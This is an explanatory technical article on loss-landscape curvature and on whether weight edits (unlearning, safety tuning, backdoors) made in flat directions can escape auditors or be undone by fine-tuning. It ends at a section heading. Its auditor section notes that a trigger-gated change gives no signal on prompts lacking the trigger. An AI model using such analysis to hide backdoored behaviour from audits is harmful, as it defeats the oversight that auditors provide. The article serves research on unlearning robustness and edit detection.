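# Can Edits in Flat Directions of the Loss Landscape Be Hidden or Easily Undone?

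## What is a flat direction of a loss, and how is it measured?

A neural network uses a long list of numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. A language model has billions of weights and uses them to compute, from a stretch of text, a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on a set of examples. For language models, the loss is usually the cross-entropy, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The gradient lists the slope of the loss along each weight, and training takes many small steps in the opposite direction. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to an already trained network, using a smaller, more specific set of examples.

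An edit is a deliberate change to a model's trained weights for a particular purpose. Unlearning is meant to remove some knowledge, such as knowledge of a copyrighted book or a dangerous laboratory method, without affecting the model's other abilities. Safety tuning trains a model to refuse harmful requests. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase chosen by the person who planted it. Some smaller edits correct a single outdated fact.

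All of these move the weights. The loss climbs steeply in a few directions and hardly changes in most. An edit that keeps to the directions in which ordinary performance stays the same raises two worries. An inspector who tests ordinary performance might miss it, and later fine-tuning might wipe it out with little training. Whether either worry is justified depends on what "flat" means, which takes a little calculus to define.

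### The second-order expansion

Write θ for the trained weights and δ for the weight difference, the edited weights minus the original ones. For a small δ, Taylor's theorem gives

L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here g is the gradient at θ and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. If training has converged, g is close to zero and only the last term matters. The eigenvectors of H are directions at right angles to one another, and each one's eigenvalue λ is the curvature of the loss along it. Moving the weights a distance t along an eigenvector changes the loss by ½λt². For t = 0.1, the loss rises by 0.5 if λ = 100 and by 0.0000005 if λ = 0.0001. The first direction is sharp and the second is flat, though there is no agreed threshold between the two. A flat region is a neighbourhood in which the loss stays low whichever way the weights move, so a point with a million flat directions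 and one sharp one is not in a flat region.

The formula assumes small steps and a vanishing gradient, and both assumptions are questionable for large language models. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested the first in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*. They trained a language model of 150 million parameters on 3 billion tokens and, from regular checkpoints, ran the optimiser on a quadratic approximation of the loss instead of the loss itself. From the halfway point, the approximation predicted the true fall in loss to within 10% for at most 1.9% of the training budget. From the 90% mark, it did so for 8.4% to 10% of the budget, and 10% was the longest stretch they tried. The approximation therefore stays accurate for much longer near the end of training than earlier on. However, they continued training on the same kind of text, and the approximation could fail sooner when a model is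 fine-tuned on very different data.

Their quadratic did not use the full Hessian. The Hessian splits into two parts, H = G + R. The Gauss-Newton matrix G is the curvature the loss would have if the network's outputs were linear functions of its weights:

G = average over examples of JᵀSJ

where J holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, and S is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs. The remainder R comes from the bending of the network itself, weighted by how wrong the outputs still are, so it shrinks as the errors shrink. For cross-entropy G has no negative eigenvalues, and any downward curvature in H must come from R. G also helps with the second assumption, since it gives the leading cost of a weight change even at an unconverged model if one measures that cost by a suitable divergence between outputs, a point on which Ikram, Firouzkouhi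 and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, build an editing method.

### From losses to output probabilities

A loss can stay level while the model's answers change, because improvements on some examples offset worse results on others. Comparing output probabilities directly may be a better way to tell whether an edit alters behaviour. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log p(y) under the original weights minus log p(y) under the new ones, taken over outputs y sampled from the original model.

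Expand this in δ, as before. The first-order term contains the average gradient of log p(y), which is zero because probabilities must always sum to one. The second-order term contains minus the average second derivative of log p(y), and the same fact about the sum turns this into an average of products of first derivatives:

F = average over inputs x, and over y drawn from the model's own predictions, of (∇ log p)(∇ log p)ᵀ

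This is the Fisher information matrix, or Fisher for short, and the result is

KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

The derivation does not require a converged model. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, explain that for cross-entropy with softmax outputs, the Fisher and Gauss-Newton matrices are equal, and both approach the Hessian as the model fits its data better.

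A model with one weight, θ, illustrates the formula. It chooses between two tokens and gives the first the probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), so its Fisher is p(1 − p). At p = 0.5, changing θ by 0.2 gives an estimated divergence of ½ × 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.005, close to the exact value of 0.00499. At p = 0.99, the same change gives only about 0.0002. When a model already assigns one answer a probability near 1, a small change in its weights barely changes the probabilities.

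### What the measured spectra look like

For a model with seven billion weights, the Hessian H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, too many to write down. But approximating its product with a vector v takes only two gradient computations, one after moving the weights slightly along v and one after moving them slightly the other way. The difference between the two gradients, divided by the distance between the two points, approximates Hv. A method called stochastic Lanczos quadrature uses such products to estimate the whole spectrum (all the eigenvalues). It starts from a random vector, multiplies by H m times, removes from each new vector its overlap with the earlier ones, and condenses the results into an m-by-m matrix. Each eigenvalue of the small matrix represents a group of eigenvalues of H, with a weight that estimates the size of the group. This works because a random vector overlaps,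 on average, equally with every eigenvector of H.

In *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017) computed exact Hessians for networks of around 5,000 weights and found the now-familiar pattern of many eigenvalues near zero and a few large outliers. When they trained classifiers on 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 clusters of points, the number of outliers matched the number of classes to within one. Widening the hidden layers of a digit classifier from 10 to 70 units added more eigenvalues near zero but left the large ones unchanged. Many eigenvalues are near zero partly because the training examples contribute a limited number of directions to G. In a network with a single output, each example contributes one, so with M weights and N examples at least M − N eigenvalues of G are exactly zero.

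Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, measured the Hessian eigenvalues of image classifiers, most of which had more than ten million weights. More than 99.99% of the eigenvalues were close to zero. Each of the corresponding directions was nearly flat, but in one converged network without batch normalisation (a common rescaling of activations), the eigenvalues in a small interval around zero together made up almost half of the total curvature, counted in absolute value.

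Language models show a similar pattern, but with a less clear boundary. Meterez and colleagues ran 1,200 Lanczos steps on their 150-million-parameter model, enough by their rule of thumb to resolve eigenvalues about a million times smaller than the largest. At small and medium batch sizes, the spectrum had a distinct group of large eigenvalues, called the head, roughly as many as the 8,192 tokens in the vocabulary. The head lay mostly in the unembedding layer, which converts the last internal state into token scores. The split between the head and the other eigenvalues vanished at a batch size of 1,024, which they attribute to how the Adam optimiser rescales the weights. The eigenvalues below the head followed a power law, falling with rank i roughly as i^−0.96 for the Gauss-Newton matrix and i^−0.65 for the Hessian. Their directions were spread over the layers roughly in proportion to each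 layer's number of weights. The Hessian also had negative eigenvalues, some of them large once Adam's rescaling was included.

There are far more tokens than it would take to constrain every weight, so counting alone does not force any eigenvalue to be zero. In the range that Meterez and colleagues could resolve, the eigenvalues decline gradually, with no sudden drop. An exponent near one means that ranks 100,000 to one million hold about as much total curvature as ranks one million to ten million. An edit spread thinly over millions of "flat" directions may therefore still raise the loss. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that a step of length η in a random direction raises the loss, to leading order, by η²/2 times the average eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix.

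Measurements of the largest models are much coarser. *HessFormer* (2025) measured a DeepSeek model of 70 billion parameters but could not go beyond ten Lanczos steps, because rounding errors then produced "ghost" eigenvalues, which are spurious copies of real ones. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, published a spectrum for OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model, again from ten steps and on passages of only 64 tokens. The spectrum contained very large negative eigenvalues, which they take as a sign that the model had not memorised that text. By the rule of thumb that gave a factor of a million above, ten steps resolve eigenvalues down to about a hundredth of the largest. That is enough to measure the sharp end of the spectrum but almost none of the flat end. All detailed knowledge of the flat end of a language model's spectrum comes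 from models hundreds of times smaller.

### Finding the directions themselves

A spectrum shows only how many directions are flat. To steer or check an edit, a person also needs to know which directions those are. The usual tool for finding them is K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which James Martens and Roger Grosse proposed in 2015 to speed up training.

K-FAC approximates the Fisher separately for each weight matrix. Let a be the vector of activations that enters the matrix, and let s be the gradient of the loss at its output. For a single token, the gradient with respect to the matrix is the outer product saᵀ, so each entry of the layer's Fisher is an average of a product of two entries of s and two entries of a. K-FAC averages the s part and the a part separately and multiplies the results, as though activations and output gradients were independent. It therefore needs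 only the covariance matrix of the activations and that of the gradients. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, these two matrices hold 34 million numbers in total, while the full Fisher block would hold 280 trillion.

If u is an eigenvector of the gradient covariance with eigenvalue λ, and v is an eigenvector of the activation covariance with eigenvalue μ, then the matrix uvᵀ is a direction in weight space with estimated curvature λμ. The direction is flat if the input pattern v is weak or rare in the data, or if the output pattern u makes little difference to the loss. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) ran about 20 million tokens through a language model with seven billion parameters, accumulated both covariances for matrices in its feed-forward layers, and sorted the resulting directions from high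 curvature to low.

Some evidence supports the approximation within a layer. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2020) found in *Dissecting Hessian* that the top eigenvectors of a layer's Hessian have low rank when reshaped to the form of the weight matrix, and that a Kronecker factorisation accounts for this. Their evidence concerns the sharpest directions, whereas an editor would use flat ones.

K-FAC is less accurate between layers because its usual form ignores their interactions. Granziol and Juarev measured the error from treating each layer separately. They multiplied the Hessian by a random vector, repeated the product with everything outside one layer set to zero, and compared the two results within that layer. A perfect approximation would have a relative error of 0 and a cosine similarity of 1. On a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, the relative error averaged 0.94 and the cosine similarity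 0.31. On a 1.3-billion-parameter coding model fine-tuned on code, the figures were 1.21 and 0.004.

The first pair of numbers looks sound, but the second seems unlikely to measure coupling alone. The full product includes the layer's own product as one of its terms, so for a random vector the two should be positively correlated however strongly the layers interact, and the relative error should average no more than about one. Numerical noise may have contributed. Even so, the Qwen result shows that most of a random change's effect on a layer's gradient comes from other layers.

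The Fisher matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so the damage it measures for an edit to K layers is at most K times the sum of the damage measured for each layer separately. If the change to each layer does exactly zero damage by this measure, changing the layers together also does zero damage. But if the changes to 28 layers each do a little damage, their combined damage could be up to 28 times the sum.

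Another shortcut causes an error that is harder to notice. Many programs replace the Fisher with the "empirical Fisher", which uses the dataset's labels instead of outputs drawn from the model's predictions. Kunstner and colleagues show that the difference between the two is systematic, not just noise. On examples that the model fits perfectly, every gradient is zero, so the empirical Fisher is zero and every direction appears flat, even though the true curvature generally is not zero. In the two-token model above, with p = 0.99 and the first token as the correct label, the true Fisher is 0.0099 and the empirical one is 0.0001, which is 99 times too small. A model fits memorised text nearly perfectly, so unlearning studies that use the empirical Fisher are likely to encounter this error on the text that matters most to them. Drawing one output from the model's own prediction and using it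 as the label avoids the error without extra computation.

### Flat on which data?

Every matrix defined so far is an average over examples, so it depends on which examples are used. For instance, earlier work had associated memorised examples with high curvature. Merullo and colleagues explain that this association holds for a single memorised passage, but the sharp direction differs from one passage to the next, so these directions look flat in an average over a whole dataset.

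Averaging over a dataset can reverse which of two directions is sharper. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 examples, and each has curvature 100 along a private direction, in which the other examples have none, and curvature 1 along a direction common to all. Measured on one example, its private direction is a hundred times sharper than the common one. Averaged over the dataset, the private direction has curvature 100/1,000 = 0.1, so the common direction is ten times sharper. An edit along a private direction would ruin the model's performance on one example but barely change the average loss.

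The spectrum depends more on the kind of text than on the amount. Meterez and colleagues saw no significant difference in the spectrum between 10 million and 100 million tokens from the same source, and Granziol and Juarev saw little change on a small model when they used thirty times as much of its training data. Changing what the data contain does change the spectrum, as Sagun and colleagues had already shown with the outliers in their classifiers. Springer and colleagues accordingly define a separate Fisher for each skill, such as refusing harmful requests, and average it over the prompts that require that skill. A description of a direction as flat is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the loss and the data. A direction can be flat for the retain loss, which is measured on data where an edit is meant to leave performance unchanged, but sharp for the loss that a later user trains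 on or for the test that an auditor runs.

### Flat in which coordinates?

Curvature also depends on how a network's function is written in terms of its weights. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) pointed this out in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* for networks that use the rectifier, or ReLU, which passes positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Multiplying the weights before a ReLU by a positive number α and dividing the weights after it by α leaves the output unchanged for every input. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) restates the rule for deeper networks: scaling the layers by positive factors doesn't change the output as long as the factors multiply to one. Gated feed-forward layers, common in current language models, allow a similar rescaling because their output is linear in two of their three matrices.

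The Hessian can change even when the network's function does not. Take a network with two weights, f(x) = w₂ · ReLU(w₁x), and a single training example with input 1 and target 1, under the loss ½(f − 1)². At w₁ = w₂ = 1 the fit is perfect and the Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and 0. At w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1 the function is identical, but the eigenvalues are 100.01 and 0. Curvature along w₁ alone falls from 1 to 0.01, and curvature along w₂ rises from 1 to 100. Dinh and colleagues prove that, for a network of this form, any minimum with a non-zero Hessian has equivalent minima that compute the same function and whose largest Hessian eigenvalues are arbitrarily large.

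Curvature is still meaningful, but only some statements about it hold regardless of how the weights are scaled. The KL divergence between the original and edited models depends only on their outputs, so rescaling does not change it. In the example, adding 0.1 to w₁ before the rescaling has the same effect on the function as adding 1 to it afterwards, and the quadratic formula gives 0.005 both times. However, the length of the edit, the largest eigenvalue, and membership in "the flattest tenth of directions" all depend partly on the scale of the weights.

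Scale still affects training, because the steps of ordinary gradient descent depend on it. After the rescaling, one training step changes the function a hundredth as much through w₁ as it did before, and a hundred times as much through w₂. The same fine-tuning can therefore have quite different effects on two copies of a model that answer every question identically.

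## What does curvature predict about undoing and detecting an edit?

The simplest theory treats the later training loss as a bowl whose curvature never changes. Gradient descent with step size s subtracts s times the gradient at every step. Along an eigenvector with curvature λ, the gradient equals λ times the distance c from the lowest point of the bowl, so one step turns c into

c − sλc = (1 − sλ)c

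After t steps, the distance is (1 − sλ)ᵗ times its starting value, or about e^(−sλt) if sλ is small. If the lowest point is at the original weights, c is the part of the edit that remains along that eigenvector, and it halves roughly every 0.69/(sλ) steps. The parts of an edit in high-curvature directions therefore shrink fastest.

The difference can be large, as in a model with two weights whose retain loss is ½(100x² + 0.01y²), where x and y are the changes from the original weights. An edit of length 1 raises the retain loss by 50 along x but by only 0.005 along y. If a later user trains on the retain loss with step size s = 0.005, the edit along x halves in one step. The edit along y is multiplied by 0.99995 at each step, so it takes about 13,900 steps to halve.

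The user can't avoid this by taking much larger steps. If sλ exceeds 2 in some direction, each step overshoots the lowest point and lands farther from it than it started, so the weights diverge in that direction. The curvature of 100 along x therefore keeps s below 0.02, and even at that limit the edit along y takes about 3,500 steps to halve. In general, the number of steps needed to halve an edit is at least 0.35 times the largest curvature divided by the curvature along the edit. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use this limit as a defence. They raise a model's largest curvature so that anyone who fine-tunes it must take smaller steps.

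### Whose loss is being trained?

The figure of 13,900 steps applies only to training on the retain loss. Suppose the edit along y was unlearning, and someone now tries relearning, which means fine-tuning the model on some of the forgotten material. Let the relearning loss have curvature 50 along y and its minimum at the old weights. With the same step size, each step shrinks the edit to 0.75 of its previous size, so the edit halves in about 2.4 steps.

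It is hard to see how an unlearning edit could avoid fast relearning. To remove knowledge, it has to raise the loss on the forgotten material, and the edit along y raises that loss by 25 while raising the retain loss by 0.005. This edit works so well because the relearning loss is steep along y, and the same steepness makes relearning fast. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) derive an exponential of the same form for a model's internal activations and find that the dominant components often recovered by more than 90%.

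Later training undoes the edit much faster if it includes a small share of the forgotten material. If the relearning loss makes up 1% of the later training loss and the retain loss the other 99%, the curvature along y is 0.51 and the edit halves in about 270 steps, roughly fifty times faster than on the retain loss alone.

Whether later training undoes an edit depends as much on where the later loss is lowest as on its curvature. The decay formula describes the distance to that lowest point, which need not be at the original weights. If the later data never involve the edited behaviour, as when a backdoor's trigger never appears in them, the later loss may have no slope along the edit, so training would not move the weights back. If the lowest point is at the edited weights, high curvature keeps the edit in place.

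Measurements on real networks confirm that a direction can be sharp for one loss and flat for a closely related one. *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (2026) fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on a few labelled pictures per class. At one checkpoint on a set of pet photographs, the training loss had a curvature of 21,842 along its sharpest direction. The test loss, which used pictures of the same animals, had a curvature of 14 along that direction, more than a thousand times smaller. Along the step that training took, the two losses had similar curvatures, 375 and 327.

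In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) describe a way to make this comparison on a large model with little compute. They take the update direction that one loss would produce and find the smallest step along it that raises a second loss. They then divide 2 by that step size to get the "relative critical sharpness". They tested this on OLMo-2, an open language model with seven billion weights, using updates from mixtures of mathematics and the web text from its original training. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, the relative critical sharpness for web text was about ten times that for the other tasks they tested, and it fell as they added web text. As expected, after training on a billion tokens, scores on school mathematics were best with little web text and a high learning rate, but scores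 on a general knowledge test were best when the model stayed where its original loss was low.

The tenfold difference may reflect slope as well as curvature. In the quadratic approximation, the relative critical sharpness is the second loss's curvature along the update divided by that loss's slope in the same direction. An update from mathematics may lower the loss on web text only slightly, and such a small slope would give a high value even if the curvature were modest.

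### How many samples does an auditor need?

The same two weights illustrate detection. If the Fisher equals the Hessian of the retain loss, the edit along y changes the model's output probabilities by an average KL divergence of ½ × 0.01 = 0.005 nats (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms).

An auditor who has both the original and the edited model can test which of them is answering some prompts. For each answer, the auditor subtracts its log-probability under one model from its log-probability under the other and adds the difference to a running total. Each answer moves the total towards the right model by 0.005 on average. Starting from even odds, the auditor needs a total of ln 20, or about 3, to reach odds of 20 to 1, which takes about 600 answers.

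That figure is an average, and the result varies widely by chance. For a small change spread evenly over the prompts, the variance of each answer's contribution is twice its mean, so the total after 600 answers has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of about 2.4. The total would favour the wrong model about one time in nine. To have a 95% chance of reaching odds of 20 to 1, the auditor needs about 2,100 answers. If each answer is a single token, that is only a few pages of text, so the edit is poorly hidden. A shorter edit is harder to detect, because the divergence falls with the square of the length. At a length of 0.1, the average number of answers needed rises from 600 to 60,000.

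An average of 0.005 nats can also come from a change of 5 nats on one prompt in a thousand and no change on the others. A single answer to an affected prompt typically gives odds of about 150 to 1, and answers to the other prompts give no information. An auditor who draws 600 prompts at random has a 55% chance of missing every affected one, and needs about 3,000 for a 95% chance of including at least one. But an auditor who suspects the right subject may need only one prompt. If the change depends on a trigger that never occurs in the auditor's prompts, the average change on those prompts is zero, and drawing more of them doesn't help.

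Some concentration of this kind seems to be normal. In *What a Weight Update Buys*, Shiromani (2026) computed the second-order change in output probabilities at every position of a text for weight changes from pretraining, the long first phase of a language model's training. For changes accumulated over at least 30,000 training steps, the most affected 1% of positions accounted for 21% to 72% of the total, compared with 20% for random weight changes.

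An auditor who has the weights from before and after the edit can subtract one set from the other instead of sampling answers. The difference has length 1 whether the edit lies along x or y, and whether it changes every answer slightly or one answer in a thousand a great deal. An edit in a flat direction is therefore not hidden from this comparison. The subtraction shows that the weights have changed, but not what the change does.

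### Where the formula fails

Most language models train with Adam, which divides a running average of each weight's recent gradients by an estimate of their typical size, so its steps are not proportional to the gradient. In the two-weight example, without noise and with a learning rate of 0.005, both weights start by moving 0.005 per step, although the gradient along x is 10,000 times larger. At that speed, either edit would disappear in about 200 steps, but the steps shrink as the gradient falls below its recent average, and with Adam's usual settings about a quarter of the edit is left at step 200. The edits along x and y fade at the same rate, so the flat one loses the protection it had under plain gradient descent.

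This happens only because each direction in the example corresponds to a single weight. *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall* (2026) explains that Adam cannot even out the curvature when the sharp and flat directions are mixtures of weights. Rotating the example by 45 degrees gives both weights the same curvature, 50.005, so Adam rescales them equally and the original ratio of 10,000 remains. *Towards Quantifying the Preconditioning Effect of Adam* (2024) proves that, on quadratic losses, Adam can beat gradient descent if the number of weights is small enough compared with the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. The eigenvectors of real networks are generally mixtures of many weights, so Adam's effect on a flat edit is probably between its effects in the original and rotated examples.

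Noise also weakens the effect, because Adam speeds up movement along a small gradient only when that gradient keeps pointing the same way. Training computes each gradient from a small random batch of examples, so the gradient varies from batch to batch. Suppose this noise has a standard deviation of 1 in both gradients. Adam then divides the gradient of 0.01 along y by about 1 instead of 0.01. The average movement along y falls to 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.00005 per step, and the edit again takes about 13,900 steps to halve. The gradient of 100 along x is much larger than the noise, so movement along x barely changes.

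Weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a fixed fraction at each step, can matter more than curvature in very flat directions. With a typical coefficient of 0.1 and s = 0.005, it removes 0.05% of each weight per step, ten times the rate at which the retain loss removes the edit along y. Weight decay acts like extra curvature in every direction, which is consistent with Kalra and colleagues' formula for the largest stable curvature, 2/s minus the coefficient. But weight decay pulls the weights towards zero rather than their original values, so it shrinks the original weights along with the edit.

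Rounding can preserve or destroy an edit regardless of curvature. Many developers store weights in bfloat16, a number format with only two or three significant digits. Shiromani trained a model of half a billion weights entirely in this format. At a learning rate of 0.000005, about 90% of the weights did not change, because Adam's steps were so small that the weights rounded back to their old values. An edit to those weights would survive such training, however sharp its direction. Saving an edited model in bfloat16 can also erase the edit. An edit of length 1 spread evenly over seven billion weights changes each one by about 0.000012. Near 0.02, a common size for a weight, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so rounding would remove the change.

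The assumption of constant curvature is the most doubtful one over long training. Kalra and colleagues found that their measure of sharpness for OLMo-2 fell early in training and then kept rising for the rest of it. In *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile*, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026) fine-tuned small matrices added to nine language models, with up to seven billion weights, on several tasks. The slope alone predicted well how the loss changed along a single gradient direction, but the set of directions in which a task's gradients lay rotated noticeably within 16 to 80 steps. For more than a third of the combinations of model and task pair, the order of two updates also began to matter within the range where each update was predictable by itself. A forecast of 13,900 steps from the curvature at the first step is therefore a long extrapolation. Springer and colleagues also derive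 a second-order drift that can bend fine-tuning from flat directions into sharp ones.

The formula is probably less accurate the further later training moves the weights. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) warns that fine-tuning may move them far enough for higher-order terms to dominate. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) compared fine-tuned models with linear approximations around their starting weights. The approximation was very close after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a model earns rewards for answers that a program can check. It was much worse after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates written answers. Distance may explain much of this difference, since in the released models that Shiromani measured, supervised fine-tuning moved the weights by about 15% of their total length and reinforcement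 learning by about 0.1%.

### Does training move in sharp or flat directions?

If training moved the weights only in a few sharp directions, further training could not undo an edit at right angles to them. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, found evidence that seemed to support this premise. They trained small image classifiers and measured how much of the squared gradient lay along the top *k* eigenvectors of the Hessian, where *k* is the number of classes. The share was small at first but soon came close to 1. The space spanned by those ten or so eigenvectors also changed little over hundreds of steps, and Gur-Ari et al. suggested that learning might take place mostly within it.

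Later experimenters tested the suggestion by projecting each update of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses random batches, onto either the top directions or all the others. According to *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026), updates in the top directions often failed to lower the training loss, while updates in the other directions did lower it, despite having only a negligible part of the gradient. The gradient's alignment with the top directions also vanished when the experimenters used small steps and computed gradients from the full dataset, which suggests that the alignment came from noise.

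The two-weight example shows how this can happen. Suppose noise keeps x wandering by about 0.05 around zero, while y is still at 1. The gradient is then about 5 along x and 0.01 along y, so y contributes only 0.0004% of the squared gradient. But the steps along x mostly cancel, while the steps along y add up. If the trainer keeps only the steps along x, y never changes. The gradient's direction at one moment is therefore a poor guide to where the weights end up, and training can undo an edit in a flat direction even when the gradient barely points along it.

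Over long stretches of pretraining, the net movement of the weights looks almost random. Shiromani compared pairs of checkpoints from the pretraining of Olmo-3, a newer model with seven billion weights, using a ratio called leverage. This is the Fisher curvature along the difference between the two checkpoints' weights, divided by the average for random directions of the same length. On ordinary prose, leverage was between 3.9 and 15 for checkpoints 814 steps apart and fell to about 1 by the time they were 30,000 steps apart.

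Shiromani explains the decline by modeling the loss as quadratic and the gradient noise as random. Along an eigenvector with curvature λ, the expected squared movement over w steps is proportional to 1 − e^(−swλ). Movement levels off early in sharp directions and later in flat ones, and eventually the weights have moved equally far in every direction. The decay formula contains the same exponential, so these measurements indirectly test that formula on a real language model.

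The formula fits the observed decline fairly well. It would produce that decline if the eigenvalues fell with rank i as i^−0.67 to i^−0.75. Shiromani did not measure that exponent, but Meterez and colleagues found a close value, −0.65, for the Hessian. Their exponent of −0.96 for the Gauss-Newton matrix, and therefore for the Fisher, fits less well. The distance between checkpoints also grew more slowly than the simple version of the theory predicts.

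Two studies appear to disagree about fine-tuning. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) left 36% to 92% of the stored weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for supervised fine-tuning. They then approximated each weight matrix using its largest singular components and called the largest entries of the approximation its principal weights. RLVR changed these weights less often than expected by chance. They concluded that RLVR tends to move the weights in directions of low curvature, while supervised fine-tuning tends to move them in directions of high curvature.

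Part of Zhu and colleagues' argument is a bound on the length of a training step. If the step may change the outputs by a KL divergence of at most K, and the Fisher curvature is at least μ in the directions of the step, then its length is at most about √(2K/μ). In the two-weight example, K = 0.005 permits a step of length 1 along y but only 0.01 along x. The bound limits how far a step can go in each direction but doesn't determine which direction it takes. They also didn't measure the curvature, which they considered too computationally intensive, and used the principal weights as a substitute.

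To test whether the original model's structure guides the updates, they rotated or reordered the weights of some layers without changing the model's function. In those layers, the overlap between the weights changed in different runs then fell to chance. These rotations and reorderings do not change any curvature, so the experiment shows that the pattern depends on how the weights are written down, but it is only weak evidence that curvature is the cause.

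Shiromani measured the Fisher curvature directly and found nearly the opposite. Compared with random directions of the same length, the curvature was about 5 times as high along updates from supervised fine-tuning, 388 to 1,508 times as high along those from reinforcement learning, and 378 to 22,570 times as high along those from direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. A random direction is a low baseline because its curvature is only the average eigenvalue. An update can avoid the few sharpest directions and still be hundreds of times sharper than that average.

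The two sets of observations are compatible, even though the conclusion about low curvature does not hold up. When Shiromani kept the size of every weight's change but randomised its sign, the curvature along the reinforcement learning updates fell by factors of roughly 260 to 1,200. That curvature came mostly from the combination of many small changes, which a map of the changed weights can't show.

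Much of the gap between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning seems to come from how far the weights move. In Shiromani's own supervised runs, the leverage fell steadily as the weights moved further. At the short distances that reinforcement learning covers, the released reinforcement learning updates had only 1.2 to 4.5 times the leverage of a supervised run on another model of similar size. Both kinds of fine-tuning thus begin in directions that are unusually sharp for the model's outputs, so an editor who wants to keep a change in flat directions has to do so deliberately.

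## How are edits kept to flat directions, and what do those directions store?

One way to keep an edit out of sharp directions is to charge for moving along them. In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which lets a network learn a new task without forgetting an old one. EWC computes the Fisher on the old task's data and, during training on the new task, adds the penalty

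(c/2) Σ Fᵢδᵢ²

where δᵢ is the change in weight i, Fᵢ is that weight's entry on the diagonal of the Fisher, and c sets the strength. Weights that matter little to the old task can move almost freely. But the diagonal treats each weight separately, and flat directions are usually mixtures of weights. In the two-weight example rotated by 45 degrees, both weights have a curvature of 50.005. With c = 1, EWC charges 25 for a move of length 1 along the flat direction, although the true cost is 0.005.

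### CrispEdit step by step

CrispEdit, which Ikram and colleagues published in February 2026, replaces the penalty with a limit. The editor's problem becomes

minimise L_edit(θ) subject to D(θ, θ₀) ≤ ε

Here L_edit is the loss on the new answers, θ₀ is the original weights, D measures how much the model's behaviour on the retain data has changed, and ε is a small tolerance. Penalizing the retain loss would require recomputing it throughout training, and there is usually far more retain data than edits. With a limit on D instead, the editor can measure the curvature once and reuse it for later edits.

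The simplest choice for D is the change in the retain loss, but its quadratic approximation is only valid if the gradient is zero. CrispEdit instead uses a Bregman divergence, which subtracts the change that the slope already predicts. For one example it is

D = ℓ(z) − ℓ(z₀) − ∇ℓ(z₀)·(z − z₀)

where z₀ and z are the network's outputs before and after the edit. The subtraction removes the first-order term whether or not training has converged. The second derivative of D at the original weights is exactly the Gauss-Newton matrix G. The remainder R drops out because it comes multiplied by the slope of D with respect to the outputs, which is zero at the starting point.

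In the two-token model from earlier, with p = 0.5, raising θ by 0.2 lowers the loss on the first token by 0.09501. The slope predicted a fall of 0.1, so D, the gap between them, is 0.00499. The KL divergence for the same change was also 0.00499. The two are equal because, with cross-entropy and softmax outputs, the correct label enters the loss only through a linear term, which cancels in D and leaves the KL divergence from the original predictions to the edited ones. CrispEdit therefore limits the same average KL divergence that determines how many answers an auditor needs, as long as the auditor's prompts resemble the retain data.

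To enforce the limit, the editor picks an energy threshold γ between 0 and 1, sorts the eigenvalues of G from largest to smallest, and takes just enough of them, starting with the largest, to reach a fraction γ of their total. The edit is barred from the corresponding directions. Ikram and colleagues call the remaining directions the γ-approximate null space. If the eigenvalues are 100, 10, 1 and 0.1, a threshold of 0.9 bars only the first direction, so the edit may still use a direction with curvature 10. A threshold of 0.99 bars the first two.

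K-FAC makes the projection affordable. For each weight matrix, let the columns of U be the eigenvectors of the gradient covariance, with eigenvalues λᵢ, and let the columns of V be those of the activation covariance, with eigenvalues μⱼ. Each training step then has four parts:

1. Compute the gradient Q of the edit loss.
2. Form UᵀQV, whose entry (i, j) is the gradient's component along the direction uᵢvⱼᵀ.
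3. Set to zero every entry for which λᵢμⱼ exceeds the cutoff.
4. Multiply by U on the left and Vᵀ on the right to return to the original coordinates, and update the weights.

The mask in the third step is only as large as the weight matrix, while an explicit projection matrix would be as large as the full Fisher block.

This procedure enforces the limit only loosely, because the algorithm never computes D or compares it with ε. The language-model experiments also pass the projected gradient to Adam, which rescales each weight's update separately and so can turn a step partly back towards the barred directions.

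### Why AlphaEdit has less room

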